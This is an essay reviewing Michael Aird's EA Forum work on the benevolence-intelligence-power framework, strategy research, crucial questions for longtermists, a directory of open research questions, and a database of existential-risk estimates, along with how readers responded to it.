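Aird agreed with Shulman but thought the framework technically already covered the point. The post defines power as whatever helps an actor carry out its plans. A tool that is more useful for good plans than for bad ones therefore gives more power to benevolent actors. To make this clearer, Aird added two footnotes and moved a third into the main text. Kristoffersson put the two comments on Convergence's list of topics worth developing.

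This reply fits the objection into the definition more than it answers it. People can use the definition to describe science as giving more power to honest researchers, but only after they have worked out that science favours the truth. The definition does not help them find other tools like science.

It also leaves out half of Shulman's point, which was about constraints. Under strict norms of reproducibility, a scientist who cares only about fame has to produce real results to become famous, so his growing influence may do good even though his values haven't changed. Someone who used the framework as a checklist would see a selfish actor gaining power and be wary. Aird and Shovelain can say that the threshold depends on the type of power, but then the judgment rests mainly on the type of power and much less on the actor's character. Aird accepted that a framework for assessing the tool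 directly may often be better.

Another commenter, Halffull, asked how easily an idea could spread from good actors to bad ones. Aird replied that the framework could cover this, but that he might rely more on the concepts of information hazards and memetic downside risks when an action works mainly by spreading ideas.

### Incentives and tractability

Edo Arad suggested counting an actor's incentives as part of its benevolence. The famous scientist is again an example, since universities reward academics for producing knowledge that is useful to society. In large organisations, such incentives may be stronger than anyone's morals. Aird agreed that incentives fit best under benevolence, because someone who follows them in effect values doing so, but he admitted that the fit was not very clean. He was also unsure where to put willpower, which helps an actor carry out plans but also affects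 which values the actor lives by.

Under Arad's suggestion, a company could, oddly, become more benevolent by changing its bonus scheme, even if nobody in it cared more about the future. Still, the suggestion lets the framework include Schubert's norms and institutions, which can improve people's actions without making them better people.

Marisa Jurczyk raised the question of tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort produces. She suspected that benevolence might be the hardest of the three to increase. Aird and Shovelain assume in their ranking that all three are equally tractable, so the ranking isn't enough to decide where to put money or time. In the toy formula, at B = 7 and I = 5, a unit of benevolence adds 5 and a unit of intelligence adds 3. If adding the unit of benevolence takes twice as much money or time, increasing intelligence is the better use of those resources.

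Aird called this a really important question and recommended always asking how tractable and neglected a change is. He said only beneficial increases should count. It may be easy to make people in general more knowledgeable but hard to reach only those who will use the knowledge well. He also expected tractability and neglectedness to vary widely within each factor. Teaching someone specific facts about existential risks is probably easier than making them a better critical thinker, and far fewer people work on increasing concern for the distant future than on increasing empathy. These were guesses, and Aird said a real answer would need detailed empirical work.

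### Later use

The clearest extension of the framework is Juan Gil's *Key characteristics for evaluating future global governance institutions* (2021), an intern project at Rethink Priorities, where Aird was by then working. It applies the three factors to world governments, powerful international bodies and very large companies. Gil renames intelligence "competence", because the word better suits an institution's ability to coordinate its own parts, and adds two factors: stability (how likely the institution is to keep its values and capabilities) and scope (how much of civilisation it controls).

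Stability is a useful addition to the 2020 framework, which judges actors only as they are now. A benevolent government may build an excellent surveillance system and then pass it to a successor with worse values. Gil concludes that strengthening even a benevolent institution may be bad if its values could easily change, and that making a bad one less stable may be good.

Aird and Shovelain defined benevolence by an actor's values, but Gil also takes effects into account. In a footnote, he writes that a world government that treats people poorly for a while might count as somewhat benevolent, because its mere existence would end dangerous competition between states.

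The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt reached similar ideas independently. In December 2020, Aird commented under the post that Cotton-Barratt had been developing a somewhat similar framework and had described it in an interview recorded that February.

*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes to "empower responsible actors", though its bibliography does not include the BIP post. If AI begins to speed up its own development, Forethought wants the key decisions to be made by people who are cooperative, thoughtful, humble, competent and emotionally stable, and who act for the benefit of everyone. The list mixes what Aird and Shovelain would call benevolence and intelligence.

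Forethought's argument for choosing decision-makers carefully is partly mathematical. Suppose the future is worth 1 if humanity gets two big issues right and 0 otherwise. If a different person decides each issue and each has a 50 percent chance of being right, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one person decides both, with a 40 percent chance of getting both right and a 60 percent chance of getting both wrong, the expected value is 0.4. On these assumptions, letting one person decide both issues is better, even though that person is less likely to be right about each.

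Forethought then warns that people who try to empower responsible actors may decide that they themselves are the most responsible, may behave worse once they have power, and may provoke opposition by taking influence from others. It therefore leans towards systems that distribute power, and towards gaining influence by means that work better for people who are right, such as public argument. Shulman had asked for much the same five years earlier in his comment on the BIP post.

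## Collecting research questions and risk estimates, and what readers used

Users of the BIP framework can't learn from it which risks are largest or which changes are easiest to bring about. Convergence wanted strategy research to answer such questions. Aird's largest contributions to that work were collections of open questions, other people's lists of questions, and numerical estimates of risk.

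### The case for strategy research

In *A case for strategy research*, an earlier article for Convergence, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argue that the field needs more research on strategy, the level between values and tactics. If the goal is to minimise existential risk, a strategic question is how to divide money among the risks, given how large each one is and how soon it might occur. A tactical question is how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI.

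They argue that people who work on existential risk often don't know which actions help, which make no difference and which do harm. Acting on a guess can backfire, since a clumsy approach to policymakers may make governments less willing to listen later. Research is safer, they say, because its advice is general and other people have time to correct it before anyone acts. It has also been useful before, when the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks changed the whole field's priorities.

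Rozendal and colleagues expect progress at each level of research to follow an S-curve: slow while researchers are clarifying the concepts, then fast, then slow again once the remaining questions are very hard or belong to a lower level. They advise working at the highest level where new information would still make a big difference, and they thought existential risk research was at the strategy level. They admit the case for strategy research is weaker if something like human-level AI is close, because strategic insights take time to produce results.

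Max Daniel, who had worked at two research institutes in the field, was less hopeful. He expected that whatever reduced strategic uncertainty would look more like executives debating company strategy than like Newton working out his mechanics, so he was reluctant to call it research. He liked work that helped a large funder decide on its grants, but expected little from outsiders considering in the abstract how to divide resources among risks.

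Kristoffersson agreed that outsiders could easily waste their time on the whole allocation problem, but thought they could usefully study smaller questions that feed into it. He answered the main objection by saying that the field's founding ideas had come out of research. Rozendal added that the best company strategies also rely on research by employees and consultants, and that companies can check their strategies against profit, which people working on existential risk can't do.

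Daniel accepted the history but thought that this kind of research had almost no important considerations left that it could reliably find. He wrote that Convergence could prove him wrong by delivering valuable strategy research within the next few years. This was a fair challenge, but Aird's collections can't settle it, because he made them mainly to organise other people's ideas. A commenter on *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* was similarly disappointed. The commenter considered strategy research important but had learned little from most of it, and concluded that doing it well is extremely difficult.

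Aird helped write the follow-up, Convergence Analysis' *Four components of strategy research*. It divides the work into mapping possible actions and their consequences, combining actions into strategies, modelling each strategy's effects, and choosing between the strategies. Combining comes before modelling because actions interact. For example, paying for doctorates in biosecurity, recruiting senior researchers and introducing experts to policymakers may achieve more together than separately, and the order in which they are done also matters.

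A reader asked what was new about this. Someone replied, as a personal view, that good models often seem obvious once written down, like the rule that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Most of Aird's collecting counts as mapping.

### Crucial questions

For *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), Aird wanted questions whose answers could shift longtermists' priorities, and he mostly looked for ones that met one of three tests:

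- Longtermists disagree about the answer, and their beliefs about it play an explicit part in their strategic choices.
- Some longtermists think that learning more about it would change their choices.
- Some longtermists seem not to have noticed the question, and might choose differently if they did.

Aird excluded questions on which practically all longtermists agree, so he moved natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes to a separate document because he wasn't sure anyone disagreed about them. There he also asks whether the idea that we live in a computer simulation affects anyone's decisions. His notes there are rough, and asterisks mark the works he hadn't yet read properly.

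Aird's main list nests narrower questions under broader ones. One topic is the best timing for work and donations, which includes the question of how "leverage over the future" (roughly, how much difference a given amount of work or money can make) will change. Part of that question is how the neglectedness of longtermist causes will change. If many more people start working on them, the best opportunities may already be taken by the time a patient donor gives.

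To see why the answer matters, suppose a donor can give $10,000 now or invest it for 30 years at 5 percent a year after inflation, which would turn it into about $43,000. If the causes have become so crowded by then that each dollar does a fifth as much good, waiting achieves slightly less than giving now (4.3 ÷ 5 = 0.86). If each dollar still does half as much good, waiting achieves about twice as much. Aird lists the rate at which governments or others expropriate investments as a separate question under the same topic. In the second case, a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything would reduce the advantage of waiting from about 2.2 times to about 1.2 times.

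The post contains no such calculations. Aird organises the questions and links to what others have written about them, but doesn't answer them. He hoped later work would answer them and show how an answer to one question should affect the others. Without those connections, a reader can see that neglectedness is relevant to timing, but not how much it matters compared with investment returns.

Aird also limited how detailed the questions were. He asks whether the attacker in a nuclear war would aim at weapons or at cities, but not which cities, and he admitted that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The same is true of his decision to set most moral questions aside. Milan Griffes proposed adding research on consciousness, arguing that without it, views about what matters will keep resting on intuition. Aird thought this research would be valuable but had left it out partly because he saw it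 as a question of values. Griffes would have put it under strategy. The list does include the question of whether digital beings' experiences would matter morally, which is hard to answer without some view of consciousness.

### A correction from a biologist

The list covers so many fields that Aird was bound to know little about most of them. One of his questions was how small a human population could be and still have enough genetic diversity to survive. In September 2020 Mike McLaren, who has a background in population biology, commented that genetics was probably not the most important factor.

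McLaren imagined a catastrophe that leaves 10,000 people in about a hundred scattered groups. These people would be more likely to die out because of a harsh environment, bad luck, or the loss of tools and know-how than because of genetic problems, though small populations do suffer from inbreeding and accumulate harmful mutations. The usual genetic calculations also assume that a population has been small for a long time, whereas the survivors of a sudden collapse would still carry much of the original population's genetic variety. Different groups would then lose different parts of that variety, so a few people moving between groups could restore much of what each had lost.

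Aird had suspected that genetics was not among the main factors, and McLaren's comment made him more confident. He pointed out he had also asked how many people are needed for economic specialisation. McLaren replied that the two questions together still missed chance fluctuations in births, deaths and the environment, as well as the break-up of habitats. Aird admitted he had left these out because he didn't know about them. The EA Forum version still has the original question, so only people who read the comments will find the correction.

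### The directory of research questions

Three months before *Crucial questions*, Aird published *A central directory for open research questions*, which lists existing collections of questions by field, including longtermism, AI, biological risks, animal welfare and global health. In a 2019 forum thread, *What are some lists of open questions in effective altruism?*, the user Habryka had wished that someone would collate all the lists, because having to click through each one put him off reading them. Most entries in Aird's directory give a title, an author and a year, and readers have to follow the links to see the questions. He kept adding to the directory until December 2022.

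The collection has dozens of entries on AI, divided into technical work and policy, but only one on global health and development. A commenter found this odd, given that most individual donors in the movement give to global health. Aird had warned that he probably knew less about fields outside longtermism and asked readers for additions.

The directory did help people compiling their own lists. 80,000 Hours drew on it for an article on research questions by discipline, and it influenced a Rethink Priorities list of ideas for the humanities. Effective Thesis, which advises students on what to research, expanded its own page after a reader suggested it and Aird passed the suggestion on. At least one reader also reported returning to the directory when deciding what to study next.

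But Aird later wrote that people had used it less than he would have guessed. He knew of nobody who had definitely picked and finished a project from it, which he called "surprising and sad". Edo Arad, who had published his own list of projects, said nobody had contacted him to take one on. He thought that people find it hard to work alone on someone else's problem, and see no reason to focus only on "subquestion 3.5.1". He thought recognition, useful experience and company might help.

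Aird came to much the same conclusion. He had drafted a proposal for a better database, with prizes and advice attached to each question, but dropped it, apparently because finding questions was the easy part. He turned instead to mentoring, training programmes and helping research organisations grow. The Unjournal's *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* is a narrower attempt at something similar. It covers about 39 forum posts from April 2024 to April 2026, and explains why each open question would suit the Unjournal's project of connecting such questions to academic research.

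### The database of risk estimates

Aird announced the *Database of existential risk estimates* in April 2020, four days before the directory. He had noticed that people kept citing one informal 2008 survey of researchers. It had only 13 participants, according to a later article by Beard and colleagues, and the organisers had not tested how well these people judged probabilities. Aird believed the survey had nevertheless influenced major decisions, including his own career change. He expected people to rely on the estimates in Ord's new book in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years.

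He therefore collected every numerical estimate he could find of existential risks and similarly extreme outcomes. He hoped that seeing many different numbers would keep any single one from influencing readers too much. He also put a blank spreadsheet first, so that readers could write down their own guesses before looking at anyone else's.

The database groups estimates by topic and converts them all to percentages, with the original wording in brackets. For example, Ord's one-in-two chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and fulfils its potential appears as 50 percent. On the front sheet, Aird warns that estimates in the same group may cover different periods, or that one may refer to extinction and another to existential catastrophe. The estimates are also not independent, since many of the estimators had talked to each other, so agreement between two of them is much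 weaker confirmation than it seems.

A separate sheet holds conditional estimates, such as the risk if humanity makes no further effort. One commenter thought these were more useful for decisions, because someone who hears that there is a 5 percent chance of everyone dying, whatever anybody does, may dismiss the claim. Aird replied that an ordinary estimate already includes a guess about future efforts, so one can explain that the risk would fall if people did more than expected. He also thought knowing which risks are largest helps in choosing between them.

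Aird later recognised that the database might cause the kind of harm he had described in his post on memetic downside risks. It draws attention to the numbers and away from their context, so people repeating a tentative guess can turn it into a confident forecast. Kristoffersson, who noted that he and Aird were colleagues, praised the project but warned that poor estimates might swamp better ones.

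According to its front sheet, the database was last updated on 1 May 2023. By then Aird had built a better-designed database of nuclear risk estimates, and he offered to replace the old one if someone made an improved copy. People still refer to the original, and a July 2026 forum post about funding thresholds links to it. A researcher writing about existential risks for the Estonian parliament's think-tank found a couple of new sources in the original database.

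Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, used it to help estimate the chance of a catastrophe that would make work on emergency food supplies valuable. This shows that an outside evaluator found it useful, not that its estimates are good. Aird considered it one of his most useful posts and thought it "kind of crazy" that nobody had made something so simple before.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

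Under *Crucial questions*, a reader suggested surveying thoughtful longtermists and combining their numerical answers. Daniel had once liked this idea, but he had since run such surveys internally at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk) and the Future of Humanity Institute, and had found it very hard to conclude anything from them.

Deciding exactly what to ask was difficult, for instance how to separate types of AI risk. People understood even a carefully worded question in different ways, and they also disagreed a lot. Daniel suspected that many had no stable view of the quantities and more or less made up a number when asked. Sempere noticed something similar in himself, as his intuitive estimates of the risk of catastrophe changed depending on whether he thought about one year or the next hundred.

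Aird replied that uncertainty comes in degrees, so a survey might reduce it a little without removing it. He also saw value in Daniel's disappointing results, because outsiders might wrongly assume that researchers at these institutes broadly agree.

Daniel accepted this, but still thought most such surveys weren't worth the time. Some of his colleagues thought they were harmful, because readers might fixate on the numbers or quote them out of context. Daniel compared the researchers to carpenters, who may give poor answers to strange questions about tables but still build excellent tables.

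He nevertheless approved of the database, because it shows how far apart the estimates are. His own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI this century was between 0.1 and 10 percent, and he didn't trust it much. He saw little practical difference between 8 and 10 percent. He thought a project that gave most people good reason to lower their estimate to 0.1 percent would be extremely valuable, but he doubted that one existed. He valued Ord's numbers because Ord had spent a long time working them out.

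By the end, Daniel and Aird were close to agreement. Aird suggested that experts' numbers could still show the public and policymakers that AI is a much larger risk than asteroids, even if more research would hardly change the experts' own beliefs. Daniel said he hadn't thought about communicating with broader audiences.

Many of Aird's entries came from *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, by Beard and colleagues. They find no single best way to quantify existential risk, and recommend wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing what the others think. They also complain that researchers still often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

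The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more thorough approach with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). According to Longterm Wiki's page on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups' estimates diverged, especially on AI. This fits Daniel's experience of large disagreements and suggests that hurried answers were not their only cause.

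Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, still called the result the best recent challenge to its own views on AI and awarded the institute $75,000. A careful exercise of this kind evidently can make a funder reconsider its assumptions, though Daniel had feared that such exercises would rarely be worth the effort.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk…* expresses more trust in Ord's individual estimates than in any forecasting platform or expert survey, much as Aird had predicted. The post also gives its writer's own probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100, including 50 percent from AI, 1 percent from an engineered pandemic and 0.1 percent from climate change. The writer calls these numbers poorly thought out and endorses them only weakly, so they are best quoted with those caveats.

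### What readers told Aird

The three collections drew a lot of attention. The directory has 165 karma, the database post 130 and *Crucial questions* about 104, while the post on the BIP framework has 77. Karma doesn't measure whether the work changed anything, and people who wrote to Aird directly were likely to be polite. In *Please take a survey on the quality/impact of things I've written*, published around the start of September 2020, he asked for anonymous answers and urged people with nothing nice to say to take part too.

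Aird analysed the first 21 responses. Nine people answered the question about whether his work had changed their beliefs, and most of the changes were small. They mentioned the directory, the database, the BIP post and his comments on someone's draft. Five answered the same question about decisions or plans. One said that a piece by Aird had contributed meaningfully to their own work, which Aird thought quite valuable, and another said that the BIP post might inform an important decision.

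The respondents had chosen to take part, so they may have liked his work more than the average reader did. They praised the summaries and collections, but some found his original research unimpressive, and several wanted shorter posts with a clear point or a summary at the top. One thought he was too concerned with exact definitions. Some already knew the subjects well and didn't need his explanations, but he wrote the posts partly to help newcomers catch up.

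One person replied that original research usually has a narrower audience than a summary, so fewer readers will find it useful. Aird called this a good point but was only partly convinced, since he thought people outside the audience would be more likely to call the research irrelevant to them than unimpressive. He was also puzzled because his original work and his promise as a researcher seemed to have helped his job and grant applications. He had no sign that the collections had helped them. He became more confident that the collections had been worth making, and slightly more confident that he should stay in research.
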